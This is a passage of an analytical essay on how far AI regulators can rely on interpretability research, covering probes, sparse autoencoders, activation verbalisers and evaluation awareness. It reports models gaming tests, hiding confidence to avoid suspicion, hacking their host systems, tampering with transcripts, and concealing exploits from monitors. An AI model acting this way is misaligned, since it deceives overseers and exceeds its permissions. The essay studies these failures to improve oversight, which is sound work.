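Expertise in one subject can give undeserved weight to opinions about another. Bau and colleagues argue that closed models would cause America to lose its lead, and they compare today's AI companies with AOL, which once controlled internet access for millions of people and lost out to companies that made the web easier to use. The comparison may be a good one, but it is an argument about business history, and the four computer scientists' skill with neural networks gives it no extra support. Amodei's technical expertise likewise gives no extra support to his argument about export controls.

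The advocates' best answer is that nobody else has all the expertise either. A trade lawyer can't tell whether an extra year would help the science, and a lobbyist's knowledge is no more complete than a researcher's. If everyone stayed within their own subject, nobody could recommend a policy that crossed several. Researchers can prepare recommendations with people who know how agencies work. *Troubling translation* (Meyer, 2025) studied two US efforts to bring researchers and policymakers together and found that simplifying the science wasn't enough and that the work depended on building relationships. An interpretability researcher who had worked with procurement officials for a year would probably know whether those officials could use a ranking of interpretable systems.

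### Being effective and being honest

In a 1989 interview with Discover magazine, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider described another difficulty, which he called a "double ethical bind". Scientists have a duty to tell the whole truth, with all the doubts and caveats, but they also want to prevent harm. To do that they need public attention, which tends to go to simple and frightening statements. Schneider said that each scientist had to find a balance "between being effective and being honest", and added, "I hope that means being both." Critics have often quoted him without the last sentence, which makes him seem to recommend exaggeration.

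Bau and colleagues provide an example of the bind in interpretability. Writing for an administration that wanted American dominance in AI, they put dominance in their title and stated that, with the right tools, "no cognitive mystery is beyond reach". In the same document, they also describe some of those tools as early-stage. Both statements could be true, since the first is about what may eventually be possible, but a busy official would probably remember the first.

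Advocates can also drop caveats when they repeat one another's claims. Amodei called an "MRI for AI" a long-run aspiration. The fellow at the Federation of American Scientists, citing him, wrote that interpretability "is the AI equivalent of an MRI", with only the milder caveat that the field attempts to give an understandable picture. Someone who read only the memo could easily think that such a tool already existed.

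Schneider's answer was to look for metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and to back up short statements with longer, more detailed ones. Open advocates add that researchers should label their recommendations as such. A researcher who wanted a regulator to require access to model internals could say: "Probes have caught deception that researchers planted. I don't know how often they would miss deception that arose by itself. I recommend requiring access anyway, because I think missing a deceptive model would be much worse than the expense. You should also know that my laboratory would use the access." A regulator who weighs the risk against the expense differently can accept the first two sentences and reject the recommendation.

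## The view that interpretability should have a limited voice in regulation

Some people who study AI don't want regulators to hear more from interpretability researchers. Some of these critics think the science can't deliver what regulators want from it, an objection that better methods would answer. Others think that even perfect knowledge of a model's internals would leave out much of what makes AI harmful.

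### The argument from complexity

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) sets out the technical case, starting from complex systems. These have huge numbers of parts that influence one another in weak and nonlinear ways. The whole system does things that none of its parts does, so scientists tend to study it at a higher level. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule of air, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron.

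AI models are complex systems too, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think this complexity is why the models work so well. They quote the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if people could use simple rules to determine whether an image contained a pedestrian, they would have solved the problem long before.

The next step in the argument is that an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind has to leave a great deal out. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, whereas such an explanation might fill a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If so little text could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect the explanation to omit the rare cases that no simple rule covers, which are often the dangerous ones.

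Hendrycks and Hiscott then review the field's past efforts, whose returns they call "roughly nonexistent". In 2015 researchers began making pictures of what single neurons in image models respond to, but many of the pictures were too strange to match to any human concept. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a model's decision, looked convincing until a 2020 paper showed that they barely changed when layers of the model were replaced with random numbers. In 2021 researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern disappeared when they tried other texts. A DeepMind team spent months tracing how the model Chinchilla did a single task, and its explanation held up less well when the task's format changed slightly. Google DeepMind later gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

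The failure of saliency maps tells us little about mechanistic work, because saliency maps don't try to identify a model's computations. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) lists several discoveries about model internals that helped engineers build better models. But regulators care more about safety, and on safety Potts largely agrees with the critics, although he calls interpretability one of his favourite research areas. He thinks safety gains have come mostly from behavioural tests, adjustments to training and sound software design. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering, for example, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used the model's internals to find or fix the problem.

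Hendrycks and Hiscott write about research priorities, not regulation, but a regulator who accepted their argument would rely mainly on behavioural tests, incident reports and higher-level methods. Of the higher-level methods, they favour representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty and strengthens or weakens them. Hendrycks has worked on this method, so he also has an interest in the comparison.

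Representation engineering uses activations, as probes do, so a regulator who preferred it would still need access to model internals and people who could interpret the results. The argument from complexity is therefore a reason to doubt claims to have found the mechanism behind a behaviour, but a much weaker reason to ignore all white-box evidence.

### What a partial explanation can answer

Some researchers deny that complexity rules out fuller explanations. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, agree that taking a model apart piece by piece fails to show how the whole works. They propose more mechanistic research, using the strategies that life scientists use to discover mechanisms. Potts adds that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because people built them. By contrast, *The limited upside of interpretability*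 suggests that the quickest way to predict what a complex agent will do may be to run it and watch.

Regulators don't have to settle this dispute, because they seldom need a complete explanation. Forecasters find barometers useful even though nobody can describe the atmosphere molecule by molecule. Similarly, a regulator might be able to answer one question about one incident with a tool that explains very little about the model.

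Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, an overview of interpretability tools, describes a test in which Claude Mythos Preview came across the answer key, then gave the correct answer but reported low confidence in it. Someone who saw only that answer might have taken it for a lucky guess. Anthropic used an activation verbaliser, a second AI that learns to describe activations in plain English. According to its description, the model had chosen low confidence because high confidence would "look suspicious".

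An investigator would want to know that, but should be careful with it, because verbalisers tend to output guesses when they lack information, and nobody can explain how they produce their descriptions. The case even partly supports Hendrycks and Hiscott, since Anthropic got its answer without working out the mechanism.

Another of Anthropic's findings shows why knowing what is happening inside a model may not reveal how to fix it. The company used a sparse autoencoder to study occasions when Mythos tried to hack the computer it was running on, and found active features that seemed to represent security risks and unsafe code. Suppressing these features made the model more aggressive, apparently because they also helped it reject risky actions. A regulator who had ordered their suppression based on what they seemed to represent would have made the model less safe.

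The objection about rare cases still stands, because a finding about one incident doesn't show what a model would do in a different one. Behavioural tests have the same weakness, since nobody can try every input. Rare cases are therefore a good reason to doubt any claim that a model is safe, whichever kind of evidence supports it.

### Harm that depends on how people use a model

Suppose a benefits office uses a language model to flag suspicious claims. An interpretability researcher might show that the model uses applicants' nationality, which the office would need to know. But she couldn't tell from the activations whether caseworkers have time to check the flags, managers punish them for overruling the model, or claimants who lose money can appeal. If the office handles these things badly, even a fairly accurate model could do a lot of harm.

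Researchers who take a sociotechnical view study the technology and the society around it as one system (Chen and Metcalf, 2026, *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*). Oduro and Kneese (2024) conclude in *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise* that technical assessments aren't enough to govern AI, because harm also depends on social norms, the setting, and who designs and runs a system. Data & Society (2024), the American research institute that published both briefs, wants policymakers to supplement technical audits with continuing checks on what happens in real use.

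On this view, a panel of model specialists would define the problem too narrowly before collecting any evidence. If a regulator asked whether an AI system for handling benefits claims was safe, the panel would test the model but probably wouldn't visit the office where the system is used.

This view extends beyond one institute. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (Science, 2023), Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson complained that companies were investing in technical safety research while cutting the teams working on harms from existing systems. Britain had just put £100 million into the taskforce that later became AISI. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* quotes a similar warning from the US government's National AI Advisory Committee that a narrow view of safety "will produce an incomplete view of safe AI systems".

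The argument is weaker for harms that don't depend on a user. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face on their own, and knowing how customers use those models would not explain why. But people had decided how to isolate the test environment and how closely to watch it, and someone who studies organisations would have had useful questions about those decisions.

### "Troubling translation" and its two cases

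If several kinds of expert are to advise a regulator, they need a way to work with officials. In *Troubling translation* (November 2025), Meyer and three colleagues from Data & Society studied two American groups that connect researchers with government, and questioned the common advice that researchers should "translate" their findings into simpler language.

NIST launched the US AI Safety Institute Consortium in early 2024. It had more than 290 member companies and organisations by December, when they met in person for the first time. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* called it a "bridge" between the government and industry, academia and civil society.

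The other was the Public Technology Leadership Collaborative, a network of more than 500 scholars, practitioners and officials from federal, state and local government. It matches officials with experts and helps them respond to policy questions as they come up. Data & Society's *Public Technology Leadership Collaborative* describes the network's aim as building "trust-based relationships".

Meyer and colleagues found that advice takes relationships like these as well as simpler language, which is plausible for interpretability in particular. An official who reads in a summary that a probe detected deception can't tell how much that means. If she knows a researcher well enough to call, she can ask what the probe missed and check six months later whether the result held up.

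But two cases from one country can't show how much relationships matter compared with other factors, such as better writing. The researchers were also close to one of the cases. Three of the four worked at Data & Society, whose policy team supports the Collaborative, and Meyer now sits on its steering committee. Sociotechnical researchers want things from government too. In *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI*, Marwick (2026), one of Meyer's co-authors, asked for laws that give researchers access to data, much as Bau and colleagues had asked for access to model internals.

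Relationships with government can also constrain researchers. In May 2026 NIST renamed its consortium the NIST AI Consortium and widened its aims to include innovation, investment and AI adoption. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, individuals can join only through a member organisation. Members may describe the consortium in public only in wording that NIST has approved, and must send drafts of outside articles, such as op-eds, to NIST for clearance. A researcher might find it easier to criticise the consortium's work from outside.

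Meyer and colleagues end by recommending existing routes into policymaking that academics may not know about. A 1970 US law, for example, lets federal agencies take on outside experts for temporary assignments, a practice that Ho, Martin and O'Connell (2024) say legal scholars have largely overlooked. A few months inside an agency would give an interpretability researcher time to learn what its officials can use.

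### One seat among several

In practice, a limited voice would mean one seat for an interpretability researcher on a mixed panel. The other members might include a behavioural tester, a security engineer who investigates incidents, a social scientist who studies workplaces that use AI, and someone who speaks for the people affected. Data & Society's *Response to Request for Information (RFI) Related to NIST’s Assignments* (2024) asks for civil society and historically affected communities to take part in setting safety standards.

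The panel would consult the interpretability researcher on specific questions. After the Hugging Face break-in, it might ask whether the models' activations resembled those from earlier cases in which a model had recognised a boundary and crossed it. She could answer that and say how often the comparison had misled people before. If the panel asked whether the models were safe to release, she would provide part of the evidence and her colleagues would provide the rest.

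NIST's consortium already comes fairly close to giving interpretability a limited voice. None of its six task groups is devoted to interpretability, but a specialist from a member organisation could contribute to the group on evaluation methods.

Whoever writes the questions strongly influences the answers, and officials who know little about activations may never ask about something a specialist would have noticed. Specialists should therefore be able to suggest questions and raise unrequested warnings. There is also a case for a permanent seat, since a researcher whom officials call once a year is unlikely to build the kind of relationship that Meyer and colleagues describe.

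A panel can also easily ignore a single member. The few ethicists on the EU's earlier expert group didn't stop its proposed red lines from being dropped. A panel could reduce this risk by publishing each specialist's answers separately from its joint advice, so readers can see where the two differ.

### If models recognise the tests

A regulator who gives interpretability a limited voice will rely heavily on behavioural tests, which are informative only if a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently, and a simple calculation shows how much the extent of this evaluation awareness matters.

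Suppose a model has a 10% chance of misbehaving in each test it doesn't recognise, and never misbehaves in tests it does recognise. If it recognises none of 100 tests, the probability that testers see no misbehaviour is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. If it recognises 50 of them, the probability is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But if it recognises 95, the probability rises to 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the model will probably pass.

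Running ten times as many tests would solve the problem, provided the model still failed to recognise one in twenty, but it would not help if the model recognised every test of the behaviour that mattered most. That could easily happen, because a test of whether a model would seize control of a laboratory has to put the model in a very unusual situation.

Incident reports don't have this weakness, since they describe real use, but they arrive after the harm, which would make them a poor way to learn about a catastrophe. Probes and representation engineering might still work if the regulator had access to the model and knew people who could use them.

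If Potts's own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large teams of people and AIs trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest seriously in interpretability, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise. A regulator that had dropped interpretability by then would have to find specialists and negotiate access while its tests were already failing.

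It would also have missed the best time to check the methods. While behavioural tests still work, researchers can compare a probe's readings with the model's later behaviour and count the probe's mistakes. That will be much harder once models detect nearly every test.

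## How much weight interpretability evidence can bear

Advocates, brokers and sceptics disagree about the adviser's role partly because they disagree about the evidence. A researcher who thinks a probe reliably reveals deception has more reason to recommend blocking a model than one who thinks the probe often misses it. Interpretability methods support some kinds of claim much better than others, so how far a regulator can rely on the evidence depends heavily on what it has asked.

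### Four claims, from easier to harder

A small case from Anthropic's pre-release audit of its model Claude Opus 4.6 illustrates four claims a regulator might hear. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a test in which a user asked Opus to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus answered 491 without mentioning the conflict, although its instructions told it to report results accurately.

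The most modest claim is that a feature is present or, more loosely, that the activations contain some piece of information. For instance, the researchers found references to deception and incorrectness in descriptions of Opus's activations at the point where it gave its answer. One clear example is enough to establish such a claim, if the description is accurate.

Showing that a feature causes a behaviour is harder. The researchers used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributes to an output. They found that Opus had calculated 491 before it received the tool's result. This earlier calculation affected the answer more than the tool's result did.

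The researchers also had to consider other explanations for the incident, such as a plan to deceive the user. The references to deception appeared only at the answer itself, not in the words before it, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy without planning to hide it. That interpretation is reasonable, but someone could accept all the measurements and still dispute it.

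A regulator would probably want a stronger claim, such as that Opus never plans to deceive users about what its tools return. The arithmetic case can't show that a dangerous property like this is absent. Because a single deceptive plan would refute the claim, the researchers would have to cover every situation Opus might meet and know that their tools would detect any such plan.

### The retreat from sparse autoencoders

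For some years many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would let them list the features inside a model. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on the tool, and in March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the team reported a test of whether the tool could do anything useful that simpler methods could not.

The team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. They trained their detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including jailbreaks that were absent from the training set. They expected sparse autoencoders to have an advantage because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training prompts.

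Linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the activations, did almost perfectly even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector using a single sparse autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training prompts. One using about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probes on the unfamiliar prompts. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes also did worse when they were given only the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, which suggests that the autoencoder discarded information about harmful intent. The team cut back its basic research on sparse autoencoders but kept them for exploratory work because they had quickly exposed misleading formatting differences in the team's own data.

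Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders on several tasks where they had looked promising. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on artificial data built from known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. A sparse autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well and still identify the wrong features.

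In December 2025, the DeepMind team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that the team had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks and would work on specific safety problems with whatever methods helped. The team thought it had lost time on sparse autoencoders by trying to improve reconstruction scores without knowing what a better score meant. Nanda had already told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead, and Wiblin reports that Nanda saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking.

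Some researchers are more hopeful. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its early evidence and that people can now understand most neurons directly, even in models with trillions of parameters. Researchers could understand almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an old image model, but they could understand 99–100% of them after ordinary design improvements that left the model's size and training data unchanged. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, presents the argument as a working hypothesis.

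Even if most neurons can be understood one at a time, researchers would still have to explain how they combine. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, hope to read a network as people read a computer program. They studied a model with one layer because some connections between features are irrelevant or even harmful to a network's behaviour, and researchers need to recognise these before they can read the rest.

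An adviser in 2024 could have told a regulator in good faith that sparse autoencoders were the best way to look inside a model. A rule requiring companies to use them would have looked dated within about a year. Newer tools also change quickly. Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) had described a more reliable version in *Circuits Updates*.

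### Turning activations into sentences

Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, published in May 2026, produced the plain-English descriptions used in the arithmetic case. It was also used for the earlier finding that Claude Mythos Preview had hidden its confidence in an answer. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study.

The first model, the activation verbaliser, receives the activations from one point in a text. The researchers insert these activations, a long list of numbers, into a fixed prompt where a word would normally go. The verbaliser then writes a description a few short paragraphs long. The second model, the activation reconstructor, predicts the original numbers from this description alone.

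The researchers compare the two lists and train both models to bring them closer together. They adjust the reconstructor directly to reduce its error, and reward the verbaliser when its description leads to a good reconstruction. Their score is

1 − (reconstruction error) / (error from always guessing the average activation).

The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the descriptions are not insightful at first but become more informative as the reconstructions improve.

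The descriptions could score well without being true or even readable. The two models could in principle have developed a private code. To make that less likely, the researchers first trained both models on ordinary summaries written by another Claude model. They later paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and the reconstructor still worked nearly as well. This is good evidence that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information, but it doesn't show that any particular sentence is correct.

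### Unspoken evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

One of Anthropic's tests places a model in a fictional company to see whether it will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined, and its written reasoning did not mention a test. But the verbaliser's output included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

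A single quotation could easily be a mistake, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for the same thing in 16 evaluations. They chose 50 points at random in each of the model's responses, produced a description for each point, and counted a transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. For comparison, they applied the method to 50 transcripts of people at Anthropic using Claude to write code. It flagged two (4%), both conversations about designing evaluations.

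In 10 of the 16 evaluations, the method flagged more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those 10, the model never mentioned in writing that it was being tested, so testers who only read the transcripts would have seen no sign of a problem.

No one can directly observe whether Opus recognised a test, so the researchers changed things that should affect its recognition and checked whether the measurements changed as expected. Test transcripts generally scored higher than transcripts from real use. Scores rose when the researchers steered the activations towards a pattern associated with testing and fell when they steered away from it. The researchers also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, and the scores fell or stayed the same, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

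On this evidence, a researcher can tell a regulator that Opus showed more signs of recognising one test than another. But the score depends on how many points the researchers sample and on their arbitrary decision to count a transcript after a single hit, so they warn that a score of 20% does not mean the model recognised the test 20% of the time.

The method also makes many mistakes. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a particular source that the text didn't mention. Its false statements were usually related to the subject, and its statements about broad themes were true more often than its names or quotations. Statements that recurred at several neighbouring points were also more reliable. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes in the descriptions and treat the details with suspicion.

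The researchers could check the verbaliser's statements about a text against the text itself, but they have nothing similar for checking its statements about the model's reasoning, which are the ones a regulator would care about most. The verbaliser is itself a language model, so it might infer a plausible motive that the activations don't contain.

The method also takes a lot of computation. Each description takes about 500 tokens, the word fragments that language models produce, and describing every point becomes impractical in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. An agent that works for hours can easily exceed that, so an auditor would have to decide which parts to examine. Anthropic released the code and versions of the tool for open models, so outsiders can test the method, but they can't repeat the work on Opus 4.6 without Anthropic's permission.

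### Showing causes and explaining incidents

Steering experiments provide some of the best white-box evidence, because researchers can measure the effect in ordinary behaviour. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. Nanda and colleagues explain that the model had become much better at recognising the tests and choosing the most ethical action. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted the pattern associated with testing from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

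The experiment is convincing evidence that the original score was misleading. A regulator who saw only that score would have thought the model safer than it was. But the experiment is much weaker evidence of the model's true rate of misbehaviour. The 8% figure could be too low, because the steering removed only part of the evaluation awareness. It could also be too high, because steering can disturb other parts of a model's processing, as it did when Anthropic suppressed risk-related features in Mythos.

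Causal results can also be fragile. In another experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a prompt in which even numbers earned a reward but the user asked for an odd number. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbaliser's description and used the reconstructor to turn that edit into a change in the activations. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often. But small changes to the prompt could alter its answers considerably, and the behaviour apparently doesn't occur through Anthropic's public interface.

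Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that steering one feature restored a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 48.1% to 93%. The researchers asked readers to treat such findings like a colleague's preliminary experiments at a lab meeting.

An explanation is more convincing when investigators can confirm it without relying on the model's internals. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The verbaliser's descriptions of the model's internals referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and where little in the prompt suggested it. This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated the prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples, which confirmed the explanation independently of the verbaliser.

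Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had much less to work with. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI trying to work out what its agents had done, relying mainly on about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their transcripts, and METR found successful small-scale tampering in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

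Henry searched METR's 91-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none. METR could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. So the public reports on one of 2026's most serious AI incidents give no sign that white-box evidence helped to explain it. Better access might have helped, but perhaps not much. Nanda and colleagues had warned the previous December that most interpretability techniques work poorly on large models that act as agents in complex environments and reason at length.

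### What Anthropic now wants from interpretability

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team described a change in its priorities (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team used to focus on a long-term plan to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but now gives more attention to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to detect misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down, and to trace unwanted behaviour to its causes. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

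One reason is that models' written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Someone who reads only what these models write will therefore tend to miss more than before.

Real incidents are another reason. Lindsey mentions AIs that directed cyberattacks at real people and systems, and others that tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators often want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, which is a natural question for interpretability.

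Both laboratories have moved towards partial methods that help with particular problems, for somewhat different reasons. DeepMind's team was disappointed with what its main tool had achieved, whereas Anthropic's update stresses how urgently safety teams need help. This need will lead companies to base more of their decisions on white-box evidence, but it doesn't make the methods more reliable. Regulators will have to judge those decisions whether or not they trust the methods.

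### Why absence is hardest to show

Laws increasingly call for the kind of evidence that is hardest to produce. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, May 2026), a position paper, reviews 21 laws, guidelines and similar instruments. It argues that governments now want evidence that models lack hidden objectives, won't escape control and have limited power to cause a catastrophe, but rely mostly on behavioural tests and company documents.

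Seth and Sankarapu's main argument is that a model that hides an objective perfectly during testing produces the same record as a model that never had the objective, so no amount of skill in reading the record can distinguish the two. They restrict this argument to claims with very serious consequences, and consider behavioural tests sufficient for other purposes, such as measuring a model's bias.

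They also concede that mechanistic interpretability is not mature enough to fill the gap on its own. They call a safety claim "fragile" if outsiders can't check it under similar conditions, or if the testers' findings don't support it. White-box evidence can easily fail on both counts. They therefore propose adding probes, causal experiments and comparisons of models before and after training to existing voluntary agreements between companies and testers, which is much less demanding than a legal requirement to prove safety.

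Researchers who examine a model's internals can also miss evidence by looking in the wrong place. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their method on a model that developers had deliberately trained to exploit known faults in its scoring system and to conceal this. When the researchers read activations from just before the middle of the model, the method's descriptions mentioned those faults, and sometimes named the fictional study from which the model had learned about them. When they read a layer two-thirds of the way through, those references disappeared. An auditor who read only the later layer could have truthfully reported that the tool found no sign that the model knew what it was exploiting.

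In their blackmail test, some transcripts contained written statements that the situation looked like a test, yet the method flagged fewer transcripts than simply reading them did. Even right next to those statements, the method's descriptions didn't mention a test. The researchers also suspect that some information in a model can't be put into words, perhaps including the trigger for a hidden behaviour. So a lack of worrying descriptions is weak evidence that a model has nothing worrying in it.

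Researchers at the Alignment Research Center are trying a more direct approach. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to follow the structure a model acquires during training and use it to estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically. If this worked, they could estimate the probability of a failure that had never happened in any test, which would be much closer to what regulators want than a list of features. But Winer presents the process as something ARC hopes to develop, with several parts still missing, so regulators can't rely on it yet.

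### A hypothetical probe

Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which linear probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. An official can't conclude from these figures alone that a flagged response is almost certainly deceptive, because that also depends on how common deception is among the responses being checked.

Take a hypothetical model that produces one deceptive output in every 10,000, and a probe that catches 95% of deceptive outputs and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. A million outputs would give these results:

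| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags (about 0.9%) are correct. The probe is still useful because reviewers can find nearly all the deception by checking about 1% of the outputs. But a regulator who fined the company for every flag would be wrong more than 99% of the time.

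A flag from the same probe would be much stronger evidence in an investigation. Suppose investigators already have reason to think that one in ten of the outputs they are examining is deceptive. Among 1,000 such outputs, the probe would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 9, so about 91% of its flags would be right.

A second test also helps. In the original example, if the second test had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, an output that both flagged would have a 47% chance of being deceptive. But two probes trained on the same examples would probably share many mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller. This is one reason to value evidence that doesn't come from the activations, like the faulty training data in the Russian case.

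Suppose the company runs 10,000 trials and reports zero detections. If the probe flagged nothing, something has probably gone wrong, because it should have wrongly flagged about 100 honest outputs. A more sensible report would say that reviewers checked every flag and found no deception. This example assumes that the reviewers made no mistakes.

If the true rate of deception is *r*, the probability of this result is

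(1 − 0.95*r*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

If the model were deceptive at the example's rate of 1 in 10,000, the company would still have about a 39% chance of finding nothing. That chance falls to 5% at a rate of about 1 in 3,200, so zero detections rule out higher rates at the usual 95% level of confidence, but not lower ones. A model that produced a million outputs a day could still deceive people more than 300 times a day. To rule out rates above one in a million, the company would need about three million trials.

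Even these limits depend on two generous assumptions, one of which is that the probe catches 95% of the deception that matters, not just 95% of the deception that researchers plant. If it caught only 5% of the deception that matters, the same result would rule out only rates above about 1 in 170.

The other assumption is that the trials resemble real use. In the experiment with the two years, no number of trials with 2023 prompts would have exposed the hidden behaviour.

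### Whether auditors use the evidence well

Even accurate evidence can mislead if an auditor applies it badly. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) tested whether audit reports rely on internal evidence that is irrelevant to the case. The auditor was a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, which had to interpret 60 passages from AI laws and policy documents and cite evidence for its findings.

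Yoo kept the passages and instructions the same and varied only the supporting evidence, in ten ways, producing 600 reports. Some evidence packages contained notes and quotations from the passage. Others contained white-box evidence about how a second model, Gemma 2 2B, processed it, including sparse autoencoder features with readable labels. Human reviewers scored reports from four of the ten conditions on a scale from 1 to 5.

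| Evidence supplied | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Notes on the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| White-box evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |

Higher scores are better except in the last column. White-box evidence alone barely affected correctness, but it led the auditor to tie its claims less closely to the passage and to misuse more evidence. The reports with both kinds of evidence were the most useful, but their packages also contained about seven times as many items as the notes alone, so combining the two kinds may not fully explain the result.

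In the fourth condition, Yoo gave the auditor white-box evidence from the wrong case without telling it. The auditor cited about ten items of this evidence per report, almost as many as when it had the right evidence. Reviewers gave 39 of the 60 reports at least 4 for both correctness and misuse, meaning that the auditor had interpreted the passage correctly but supported its conclusions with irrelevant evidence. Only three of those 39 reports warned that the evidence was weak.

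A human expert would probably do better than a model this small. White-box evidence also had little chance to help with this task, because the passage already contained the answer. Auditors looking for hidden objectives have no such passage. In the experiment with the deliberately misaligned model, AI agents that used natural language autoencoders could find the root cause of the misalignment without seeing the model's training data, while sparse autoencoders brought no reliable improvement.

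But the missing passage also makes irrelevant evidence harder to catch. Yoo's reviewers could see the misuse by comparing the reports with the text. An official who reads that a "deception feature" was active has nothing similar to check the claim against. Regulators could borrow Yoo's method and occasionally give their auditors evidence from the wrong model. An auditor who still reached the same conclusion with the same confidence would be making little use of the evidence.

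### Amodei's goal for 2027

In his April 2025 essay on the urgency of interpretability, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Anthropic has less than four weeks left if he meant the start of that year, or about 13 months if he meant the end.

Anthropic's researchers have used model internals to detect evaluation awareness that did not appear in Opus 4.6's output, and to trace a strange behaviour to faulty training data. In Mythos Preview, they found unwritten reasoning about how to mislead a grader. All three problems occurred in advanced commercial models, so researchers no longer have to rely only on toy examples to show that their methods can help.

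"Most" is much harder to establish, because nobody knows how many problems the methods have missed except in experiments where researchers planted them. "Reliably" is also in doubt, since the verbaliser makes false statements at a substantial rate and its measurements of evaluation awareness aren't calibrated. On the public evidence, Anthropic has not yet reached its goal, but it could still do so in 2027, particularly if AI agents speed up the research, as Cammarata expects.

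It is too early to judge Amodei's longer-term forecast of a reliable "MRI for AI", but the race he described between interpretability and model capability already looks real. Interpretability tools have improved since he wrote the essay, but models have also become better at solving tasks without writing out their reasoning. Methods that detected most problems in 2025 models might therefore still miss many in 2027 models.

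## Stating uncertain findings, and what it does to trust

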